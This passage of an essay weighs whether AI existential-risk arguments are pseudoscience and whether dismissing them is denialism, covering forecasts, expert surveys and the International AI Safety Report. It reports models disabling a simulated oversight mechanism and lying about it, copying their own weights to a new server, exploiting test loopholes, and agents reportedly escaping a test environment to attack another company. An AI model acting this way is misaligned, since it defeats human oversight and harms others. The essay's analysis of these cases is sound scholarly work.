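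However, this reply makes the theory unfalsifiable if proponents of AI risk claims take bad behaviour to show that an AI system is dangerous and good behaviour to show that it is hiding something. They can avoid this only by saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

Richards and colleagues say that extinction by a superintelligent AI "is not an impossibility", and they want some research on it to continue. They object only to making this risk a global priority alongside nuclear war and pandemics, partly because that would draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. They don't claim to have found a pseudotheory, and if they are right, risk proponents have made the ordinary mistake of overestimating a danger.

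### Thorstad on runaway growth

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI system able to improve itself would probably go from roughly human ability to vast superiority within minutes, days or at most a few years, leaving its makers little time to correct mistakes. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, calls the underlying idea the singularity hypothesis. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may reach something like human intelligence, but disputes that they would then improve as fast as the hypothesis assumes.

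In Bostrom's model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of further improvement. Suppose that effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, because the system works on itself. If the difficulty stays constant, growth is proportional to *I* and therefore exponential, which may still be quite slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumes that the difficulty falls as 1/*I*. Growth is then proportional to *I*², and intelligence approaches infinity within a finite time. In his example, it doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

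Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt this. Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, energy and materials are finite, and a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. For example, if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a computation without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole computation will never run more than ten times faster. He also points out that computing power has grown exponentially, while performance at chess, Go and weather prediction has improved linearly at best.

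Thorstad relies most on his claim that good ideas become harder to find, which contradicts Bostrom's assumption that difficulty falls. In the 1950s, for example, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Bostrom supports his assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept the doublings going only by using vastly more labour and money. He thinks artificial researchers would face the same decline, because the problem itself gets harder no matter who works on it.

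But a defender can also cite Moore's law in reply. Chip research kept up its pace for decades because effort grew fast enough to make up for falling productivity, and AI systems that do research would be a new source of effort. The pace of progress would then depend on whether effort or difficulty grows faster. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) present evidence that strong growth is plausible in machine learning. They also defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, which they think is easier to support and nearly as worrying.

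In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that copies of an AI system are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. A co-author answered that copies could retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring humans has to accept less and less talented ones. The critic replied that a company staffed entirely by copies of one researcher would be stuck with that researcher's blind spots. Both made reasonable points, but neither offered measurements.

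Even if all of Thorstad's objections succeed, part of the argument for AI risk survives. He commends attempts by several authors, including Joseph Carlsmith, to argue for existential risk without assuming runaway growth, but he thinks they have more to prove. Slower progress gives people time to react and rival projects time to compete. Less powerful systems might cause financial disasters without being able to destroy humanity. And if the danger is further away, it may make sense to leave more of the work to later generations. Critics who rely on Thorstad should therefore direct the charge of pseudotheory at belief in an intelligence explosion, which many risk proponents hold but their conclusion doesn't strictly require.

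### Probabilities without a basis

Risk proponents often state the danger as a probability. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that these figures are guesses. Forecasters can usually justify a probability by counting similar events, as car insurers do, but nothing like human extinction through AI has happened before. They can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can work out how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests also help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin agriculture worldwide, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

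Forecasters have to rely on their own judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Experienced forecasters gave a median of 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

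Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't find out whom to trust on rare risks by looking at how well forecasters have done on other questions, because nobody can detect a habit of overestimating such risks. They imagine two forecasters. One always gives the true probability of an event. The other does the same, except that she never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. It would take about a hundred million questions to be confident of telling them apart with one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion with another.

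The enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. If an examiner asked only about events with a true probability of one in ten thousand, the second forecaster would give 1% each time, and after 300 questions probably none of the events would have happened. If 1% were right, the chance of that would be only about 5%. So we can detect the habit if we have enough rare events to ask about. The harder problem is that none of them would resemble the loss of control over AI, so success with them might not carry over to that case. The argument therefore still depends on the lack of comparable events.

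Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander objected that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know. In a footnote, they put the burden of proof on those who want to limit other people's freedom, which is a respectable political principle but not evidence of how large the danger is.

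Under Hansson's criteria, a precise probability of human extinction from AI is too unreliable to trust when presented as a measurement, but a warning without a number isn't necessarily as unreliable. An engineer may have good reason to inspect an old bridge even if they can't say whether its chance of collapsing this year is 1% or 10%.

### Multiplying the steps: an example

One way to reach a probability is to divide the catastrophe into steps, estimate how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. The figures in this table are illustrative, not published estimates.

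| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2100, developers build AI that surpasses people in the abilities needed to take power | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Some such system has goals that conflict with human welfare | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| People don't notice the danger or don't act on it in time | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| The system gains control that people can't take back | 10% | 30% | 60% |
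| The result is extinction or a comparable catastrophe | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| **All five steps** | **0.01%** | **1.3%** | **20%** |

Both ends of each range are defensible on present evidence, yet the highest result is about two thousand times the lowest. Someone who shares Richards's confidence in checkpoints will choose a low figure for the third step, while someone who expects AI systems to hide their goals will choose a high one. Thorstad's doubts about rapid growth favour a low figure for the fourth.

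Much smaller changes also matter. Adding ten percentage points to each of the middle figures raises the result from 1.3% to 3.8%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 0.3%. Nobody knows any of these inputs to within ten points. The errors often aren't independent, which makes them less likely to cancel out. A person who distrusts AI companies, for instance, is likely to choose high figures for several steps.

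Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used a more elaborate calculation of this kind to reach a best estimate of about 1.6%. Bates warned that averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by orders of magnitude. The ordinary average of the lowest and highest results in the table, for example, is about 10%, more than twenty times their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 0.45%. A commenter on *Dissolving AI risk*, the online version of the essay, thought Bates was far too confident that the geometric mean was the right choice. Bates replied that he had sounded surer than he intended, and that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary average too.

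The method isn't biased towards alarm, because a forecaster who leaves out other routes to catastrophe will get too low a result. It can also help two people find the step they disagree on. But anyone who presents the final percentage as a finding about the world is claiming knowledge that nobody has.

### Are the standards lower?

Bareis and colleagues offer the broadest evidence that risk proponents accept weaker support than other fields would. They searched two databases in September 2024, found 233 entries, and removed duplicates and papers that were only marginally about the subject. At least two people read each of the remaining 81. They report that calculations of probabilities and dates are very common. Many of the papers compare AI with humans, and a considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness or similar mental states, usually without showing how a machine could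 acquire them. Almost none discuss the chips, energy, money and politics that AI development depends on.

These weaknesses are serious, but the review doesn't show how common most of them are, because it uses "many" or "some" and seldom gives a count. Its search terms, such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", also favour papers about the ultimate catastrophe over technical studies of how present systems fail. A critic can reply that measurements are missing for exactly the step from present systems to an uncontrollable future one.

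Thorstad found a clear case of this in the philosopher David Chalmers's defense of the singularity hypothesis. Chalmers claims that whenever designers become more intelligent, their ability to design intelligent systems grows in proportion. His evidence is that Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person would have designed nothing important, though the difference in intelligence between them was fairly small. This supports a general law with a single observation, from a time when the easiest discoveries hadn't yet been made. It also confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer.

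Risk proponents can answer that nobody can measure a catastrophe before it happens, and that waiting for proof could be fatal. This is a good argument for taking precautions, which Hansson allows when the evidence is valid but insufficient, but not for believing that the catastrophe will happen. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down. The charge of lowered standards is therefore fair when proponents base confident predictions on evidence that is only good enough to justify precautions.

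### Deference to founders

Hansson found that followers of many pseudotheories treat a founder's word as beyond question. In the AI risk debate, the obvious candidates for such a founder are Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bareis and colleagues name Bostrom as a key figure of reference in the papers they read, and Häggström calls *Superintelligence* the "outstanding modern classic" on the subject. Narayanan and Kapoor write that in the AI safety community, stating a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment to the cause. That would be a sign of group loyalty, which can discourage dissent even without a revered founder.

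There is better evidence that AI risk proponents don't defer to authority. Häggström warns readers that Bostrom's book predates modern generative AI, and he defended the orthogonality thesis against critics with arguments rather than appeals to Bostrom's authority. Carlsmith and others have tried to rebuild the case for AI risk without Bostrom's fast takeoff. Yudkowsky founded an institute to bring about the singularity sooner, but later abandoned that position. Tom Davidson, who helped write the reply to Thorstad, had earlier given Thorstad comments on a draft of his attack. A leading homeopath would be unlikely to help a critic improve a paper against Hahnemann. Many risk proponents admire Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but none of this shows that they treat either man's word as settling a factual question.

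### Unsupported or pseudoscientific?

If Thorstad is right, the singularity hypothesis has no good evidence behind it, like many untested ideas in ordinary science. It would be pseudoscience only if it also met Hansson's criterion of pretence.

In one of the papers in the review by Bareis and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, perhaps through extinction. This claim is much more definite than "AI might escape our control", and if the inputs to such a forecast are as uncertain as those in the table, nobody can reliably know that it is true. But Dung set out his reasons in an academic journal, where other philosophers can criticize them. A biochemist who does one bad experiment on proteins isn't a pseudoscientist, and publishing one overconfident argument doesn't make Dung the promoter of a pseudotheory either.

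The accusation of pseudotheory would be much stronger against a movement whose leaders taught the public that catastrophe was certain, or quoted percentages as if they were measurements, and kept doing so after critics had explained the problem. The weakness of the evidence for AI risk doesn't by itself show whether leading proponents assert their conclusion this way or only propose it.

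## The case that dismissing AI risk is science denialism

Risk proponents compare critics who dismiss the danger to people who denied that smoking causes cancer or that burning fossil fuels warms the planet. Roman Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) makes this comparison in detail. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, adapted the wording of Wikipedia's article on climate change denial to define AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He thinks denial is often implicit, as when people accept the science but do nothing about it.

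Yampolskiy does not use Hansson's account of denialism, but it strengthens his accusation. AI companies are trying to build machines that outperform people, and nobody can yet prove that such a machine will do what its makers want. Thousands of practitioners have signed open letters asking for work on the problem. Like climate science denialists, critics keep repeating objections that researchers answered years ago. They want proof of a catastrophe before anyone takes precautions, and nobody could supply that proof in time. Many critics would lose money, status or research funding if governments restricted AI.

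This case works only if there is a well-supported finding for the critics to reject.

### What the critics object to

Yampolskiy collected about thirty-five objections to AI risk and sorted them into six groups. The table gives one from each group, with his answer.

| Group | An objection | Yampolskiy's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far away to spend money on now | Safety methods may take even longer to develop |
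| Technical | We can always turn a misbehaving system off | Computer viruses are much simpler, and we can't just turn those off |
| AI safety | Nobody can do safety research until superintelligence exists | Researchers have already published a great deal of it |
| Ethical | It would be good if more advanced beings replaced us | Most of humanity disagrees |
| Bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried | This misrepresents them, and a majority can be wrong |
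| Miscellaneous | Governments will regulate AI and prevent problems | Laws against hacking and spam have worked badly |

Most of these objections, however weak, can't be science denialism because they don't contradict any scientific finding. Preferring to spend the money on pandemics is a judgement about priorities. Wanting humanity to be replaced is alarming, but it is also a preference. The belief that we could turn off a superintelligence is a prediction about a machine that nobody has built.

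Some critics object that a machine can never generate a novel plan, and this technical objection comes closer to science denialism. The idea goes back to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century. Yampolskiy answers that modern systems have already generated such plans. Someone who has seen good evidence of this and still teaches that it is impossible is rejecting a finding about existing machines.

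Some of Yampolskiy's arguments are so weak that rejecting them doesn't count as denial. He tells people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible that even a tiny probability matters when multiplied by "the infinite value of the Universe". The same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable disaster. He also considers it nearly undeniable that people who would build a malevolent AI on purpose pose a risk. Such people may well exist, but that doesn't show they could build a machine that can defeat everyone else.

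Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the objections differently in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, which Yampolskiy quotes at length. When Russell explains the risk to a technical audience, some listeners deny it and give a reason it can't be real. Others deflect it by accepting that the problem is real but saying we shouldn't try to solve it, because it is unsolvable, less important than something else, or better left unmentioned. The rest propose a quick fix, such as keeping the system in a box.

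People who deflect the problem or propose a quick fix accept that the danger exists, so they aren't denying it in Hansson's sense or any other. Even where Russell writes of "denial", he is only using the everyday word for a first reaction, and he grants that some of the reasons people give are substantial.

Stuart Russell is harsher on AI researchers who say that their field will never reach its long-term goals. He compares them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of fuel first. This is a fair criticism of anyone who raises money to build human-level AI while telling the public that it can't be built. But many researchers only want better translation software or medical scans, and whether the field will reach human-level AI is an open question.

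### Existing and future systems

Yampolskiy considers it "pure denialism" to deny the risk from existing AI systems. He thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word for doubting the risk from future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test the safety of a machine that doesn't exist.

This concession withdraws most of the accusation. Yampolskiy uses "AI risk" for short-term harms, such as discrimination and automated crime, as well as for the danger from superintelligence. Many prominent critics accept the short-term harms and complain that they get too little attention. They doubt that AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, which makes them sceptics by Yampolskiy's own wording. He doesn't use that wording consistently, though, and later in the same paper he calls the legitimacy of the risk from uncontrolled AI "undeniable".

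His line is close to, but not quite, the one that follows from Hansson's definitions, which depends on whether a claim is well supported. Scientists can have good support for claims about the future, as when astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead. Someone who accepts all the warming measured so far but rejects well-supported projections of further warming is still denying climate science. Conversely, much about the AI systems already in use is unknown, and people can disagree about it without denying any science.

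A line between existing and future systems also moves as new systems appear. When Yampolskiy wrote, the harms he listed for existing systems mostly concerned privacy, discrimination, crime and armed conflict. By September 2026, there were reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, as The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'* recounts. A person who now says that no AI system has ever acted outside its makers' control has to reject such reports, though a person can accept them and still say that no AI system will ever wipe out humanity.

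In a longer survey, also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) distinguished denialists from sceptics differently. For them, a denialist thinks the danger is negligible or far outweighed by the benefits, whereas a sceptic accepts some danger but doubts its extent. This version no longer mentions a consensus, so someone can count as a denialist merely for weighing benefits and risks differently. They also sort the objections by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", which assumes that the objections are mistaken.

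### Whose consensus?

The main reply to the accusation is that there is no scientific consensus to deny. Yampolskiy's evidence for a consensus includes open letters, new research centres and industry coalitions. He also quotes an earlier paper he co-wrote, which says that sceptics dismiss the "scientific consensus of the AI Safety community". But people who think the danger is imaginary seldom choose careers in AI safety. Agreement within the field is therefore weak evidence that the danger is real, for the same reason that Hansson doesn't rely on homeopaths to judge whether homeopathy works.

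AI specialists outside that community have reached the opposite view. In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had a panel of experts consider the field's long-term future. The panelists reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion and reported "overall skepticism" about that prospect and about a large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They also recommended telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were. Yampolskiy wants to "update and de-bias" this recommendation. If denial means contradicting what the specialists agree on, risk proponents were closer to denial in 2009 than the panel was.

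The panel's report shows that in 2009 a person could dismiss the risk of losing control of AI with the support of leading specialists. It can't settle the question today, because the panel's members had not seen any of the systems that people now worry about, so showing what experts currently think requires separate evidence.

Yampolskiy would answer that most AI researchers are the wrong experts. He writes that somebody who knows everything about cement doesn't necessarily know where to put the emergency exits. This is a good point, since people who are good at making a system work may never have studied how it fails. However, fire safety engineers can use studies of burned buildings to show that they know more about emergency exits than cement makers do. AI safety researchers can study the failures of existing systems, but they have no failures of superintelligent systems to study.

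He also undermines his own definition. When critics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he replies that facts don't depend on a vote and that most scientists were once wrong about continental drift. By the same reasoning, contradicting a consensus isn't enough to make somebody a denier. The accuser has to produce the evidence that the consensus rests on.

Yampolskiy distrusts AI developers who are calm about the risk, but critics of AI risk object to the ones who are alarmed. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Philip Ball complains that people believed two Anthropic researchers who warned of human extinction in autumn 2026 on the assumption that whoever builds the technology must know best.

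Yampolskiy suggests letting impartial juries of scientists from other fields weigh the evidence for a particular claim. This resembles Hansson's idea that the sciences form one community whose members check each other's work. If such juries found strong evidence of a danger, critics who kept dismissing it would be denying a scientific finding.

### Tobacco, oil and politics

Yampolskiy's comparison with the tobacco and oil industries is about motives. Tobacco companies assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe, and oil companies rejected concerns about the climate that they knew were justified. He argues that the salaries, reputations and stock options of AI researchers and executives depend on developing AI without restrictions. He admits that he has an interest too, since AI safety researchers benefit when their own field grows.

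But the oil companies, besides protecting their profits, disputed a finding that they had reason to believe. Yampolskiy doesn't name an AI company that is hiding comparable evidence that its systems will escape human control.

Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, made the comparison more carefully in 2018, and Yampolskiy draws on his work. Baum distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which is meant to improve understanding of a subject, from politicised scepticism, which serves some other purpose, such as avoiding regulation. He found only hints of politicised scepticism about superintelligence. Some academics seemed to want to protect the reputation of AI research, which had suffered from broken promises, and some executives had reasons to play down risks. But nobody was running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate took place in peer-reviewed journals.

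Baum expected that a campaign of doubt about superintelligence could be very effective. The uncertainty is hard to resolve, and some of the experts best able to resolve it may have a conflict of interest because they would also build the technology.

His distinction doesn't tell us who is right, because the soundness of an argument doesn't depend on the motives of the company or scholar making it. Baum took no side on that question. One of the remedies that Yampolskiy quotes from him is to "redouble efforts to build scientific consensus on superintelligence", which fits badly with a definition of denial that presupposes a consensus already exists. Another of Baum's remedies, damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, could punish critics who turn out to be right if it is used while the question is still open.

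Scepticism about AI risk has since become openly political. On 14 September 2026, President Trump called the push for caution a "hoax" and said that the same people had once predicted the end of the world from climate change. The National Memo quotes several American commentators, including Sean Hannity and Ben Shapiro, who followed him in dismissing warnings about AI by ridiculing warnings about climate change. Hannity's claim that concerns about global warming "turned out to be bunk" is plainly climate science denialism. But a person can deny climate science without being a denialist about AI, because the evidence on the two subjects is different.

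The comparison with tobacco fits these events poorly. Two days before Trump's posts, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of AI, which is not how cigarette makers behaved. Baum had foreseen that AI companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation. But if we attribute both their reassurances and their warnings to self-interest, neither is much evidence of how large the danger is.

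### Denying capability and denying danger

Several recent articles use the word "denialism" for doubts about what AI can do, rather than about whether it is dangerous. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three forms. Some journalists say AI is incompetent, some say a chatbot is only a "stochastic parrot" (a program that strings together likely words without understanding them), and others say AI's effect on the economy will be small.

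Only the first of these claims is a good candidate for denialism, because researchers can test whether a system does a task well. On the second, Mounk himself calls it an uncontested truth that chatbots work by predicting what comes next. He objects to the conclusions people draw from that when they call chatbots parrots. The third claim is a forecast, and he concedes that wholesale disruption of office work has not yet happened. He may be right that it will, but economists who expect less disruption aren't rejecting an established finding.

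Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, thinks people fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines and are in denial, the first of the supposed five stages of grief. He gives this diagnosis in "The rise of AI denialism" (Big Think) and again in "AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk" (VentureBeat), where he writes of a "collective state of AI denial".

The lawyer Richard Stevens answered Rosenberg in January 2026 in *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, published by Mind Matters. Stevens distinguishes denial, a common reaction to unpleasant news, from denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts, and objects that Rosenberg moves from one to the other without naming a single denialist. He calls this "poisoning the well" because it turns readers against the critics before they have heard the arguments. He would reserve "denialist" for people who claim, for example, that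 AI doesn't exist or that AI systems never improve.

Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute and has written in support of intelligent design, which Hansson counts as a pseudotheory. Yampolskiy thinks that people who doubt evolution are more likely to doubt AI risk. Neither point weakens Stevens's argument, which doesn't depend on biology. But his examples imply too strict a standard for what counts as denialism. A person can be a climate science denialist without denying that the climate exists, and could likewise reject well-established evidence about AI without saying anything as crude as "AI systems never improve".

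The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of the AI industry, objects for another reason. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026), she says that the label portrays opponents of AI as frightened or badly informed, when they are fighting it because of the harm it does. Opposing a data centre or defending artists against the theft of their work is a political position that contradicts no scientific finding.

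However, the factual claims that people make in support of a political position are still open to criticism. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article*, thinks that Bender and her co-author Alex Hanna let moral outrage colour their judgement of how useful AI is. Bender had suggested that a writer who wanted to know why Rome fell should ask a librarian instead of a chatbot, which Singal thought was silly. If he is right, Bender misjudged a tool, which is very different from rejecting an established body of evidence.

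The technology journalist Casey Newton treated capability and danger as a single question when he divided AI sceptics into two camps, one that thinks AI is real and dangerous and another that thinks it is fake and "sucks". In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, Riley (2024) replies that Newton misdescribes both the sceptics and their scepticism. Newton's division leaves out Bender, who thinks the industry oversells its products and that they do serious harm. It also leaves out the AI researcher Yann LeCun, as Yampolskiy quotes him. LeCun sees no reason why even a capable machine would want power, since evolution gave people that drive and engineers needn't give it to machines.

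A finding about what an AI system can do therefore doesn't settle whether it is dangerous. It can refute some reassurances, such as the claim that the system can't plan well, but whether a capable system would turn against people also depends on its goals and the controls around it. David Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) does use the word "deniers" about danger. It cites recent reports of AI's destructive power as a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Such reports can show that AI systems are already doing damage, which is a narrower claim than that they will permanently escape control.

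### Three popular arguments

Critics of AI risk can argue badly even when there is no established finding for them to deny. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three arguments common in the media and assesses their premises. The paper isn't neutral, since Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, but it sets out each premise so that readers can check it.

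The first argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. Such talk supposedly increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They conclude that some distraction is possible but the evidence for it is poor.

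Others read the evidence differently. According to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, political energy in the United States, Britain and the European Union is focused on speculative future systems. This is an ordinary dispute about what governments do. The distraction argument also doesn't deny the danger, so at worst it is what Russell calls deflection.

The second argument is that AI threatens us only through human failings, such as carelessness and malice, so if we reduced those, we would have little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. They also suspect that the premise about human failings is empty. If several research groups each acted sensibly but their results were dangerous in combination, a defender could call the lack of coordination a human failing too. But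 then every accident with any technology would come from human failings, and we would learn nothing about AI from the premise. A critic who overlooks this logical weakness has not denied any evidence.

They remark that leading figures such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun assess the risk so differently that at least one group of experts must be fundamentally wrong, and they cite this as a reason for caution. The disagreement is also a reason not to accuse either group of denying a consensus.

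The third argument is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, as Richards and colleagues claimed. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that anyone worried about a doomsday computer should not build one. Swoboda and colleagues think that deciding not to build the system is the most promising checkpoint, but it requires developers to recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. AI models have already shown abilities that nobody predicted, and no leading company joined the pause proposed in 2023.

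They have less hope for checkpoints after a superintelligence exists. They say it could earn money on the financial markets, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to other computers before anyone turned it off. They infer these abilities largely from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. Their reply is strong given that definition, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. A critic who doubts that anyone will can reject the reply without contradicting anything researchers have observed.

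Swoboda and colleagues don't accuse anyone of denialism. The faults they find are missing evidence, unclear premises and too much optimism. The statement in their paper that comes closest to pseudoscience, which they quote but don't examine, is from a 2024 interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. She said she didn't believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone, but she offered this as her own belief, not as established knowledge.

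## Is there settled knowledge about AI risk to deviate from?

A third position in the debate is that neither accusation fits, because nobody knows whether advanced AI systems will escape human control. On this view, critics who doubt that they will are not denying an established finding, and risk proponents can treat it as a hypothesis without promoting a pseudotheory. Bloomberg took roughly this position in a September 2026 article. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek retelling of the article, the best answer to whether AI will kill us all is that nobody knows, and the second best is that it probably won't, though the odds are still worrying.

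We can test this position by looking at what specialists agree on and whether they agree because of evidence or merely have similar opinions.

### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sets out what scientists know about the most capable AI systems and their risks. World leaders asked for the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a team of more than 30 writers, and over 100 experts contributed. The writers included Sayash Kapoor, who thinks extinction probabilities are guesses, and Tom Davidson, who defends a version of the singularity hypothesis. Because the writers hold such different views, the report's firm statements are unlikely to reflect the beliefs of only one camp, although, according to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent any individual's views.

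Bengio and colleagues treat several harms as established. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and both criminals and state-linked hackers use it in cyberattacks. It is also established that some models can detect when they are being tested, and that models find loopholes in tests.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and an opportunity, such as access to cloud computing or a power grid. Researchers have seen simple versions of some of these abilities in laboratories. Models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. One model copied what researchers had presented as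 its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to a new server. But the models typically failed in basic ways or got caught, and AI agents lost track of long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control. A risk proponent who claimed that the systems of 2025 could already have taken over would be rejecting this conclusion.

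Experts disagree about how likely a future loss of control is. Some consider even human extinction plausible. Others argue that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Experts also disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough for a loss of control, and nobody knows whether today's misbehaviour is an early sign of something worse. It is unclear whether present methods of keeping a system's goals in line with its makers' intentions will work on more capable systems. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent pace or speed up dramatically.

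They used evidence published before December 2025, so their conclusion about current systems applies to the systems of that time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* on the Czech site SMARTmania. OpenAI stopped them, so this wasn't a loss of control in Bengio's sense. Still, nobody should quote the February conclusion as a description of the latest systems.

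### A comparison with climate science

People who deny climate science reject findings that the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed for more than three decades. Anyone who accuses critics of AI risk of science denial must point to a comparable body of findings, and the International AI Safety Report is the nearest candidate.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it awkward for them to reject the contents later. The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the report's Office of the Chair. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback, but the writers had full discretion over the text. This left them freer than IPCC authors, but it also means that no government has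 accepted their conclusions.

IPCC authors also use a fixed scale on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Bengio and colleagues describe how the experts disagree about the likelihood of loss of control instead of giving an agreed figure. Contributors to the earlier *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major".

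The difference in evidence is larger. In 2021 the IPCC called it unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Thermometers have recorded the warming, and physicists know how carbon dioxide traps heat and can check their predictions against the record. John Cook and colleagues measured the resulting consensus in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013) by classifying the abstracts of 11,944 papers. About two-thirds took no position on the cause of recent warming, and of the rest, 97% attributed it to humans. Nobody has done a similar count of the conclusions of published research on AI catastrophe, and those conclusions would have few measurements behind them.

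A fairer comparison for AI risk is a question that climate scientists haven't fully settled, such as how much the Earth would eventually warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4 °C. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at "p(doom)", the probability of an AI catastrophe, which run from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy). These experts disagree about whether there will be a catastrophe at all, while climate scientists have already observed warming and disagree about its size.

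### What AI researchers answer

Risk proponents who want to show a consensus usually cite surveys. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The previous survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), collected responses from 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or something similar was 5%.

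AI Impacts collected the new answers in December 2024 but didn't publish them until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

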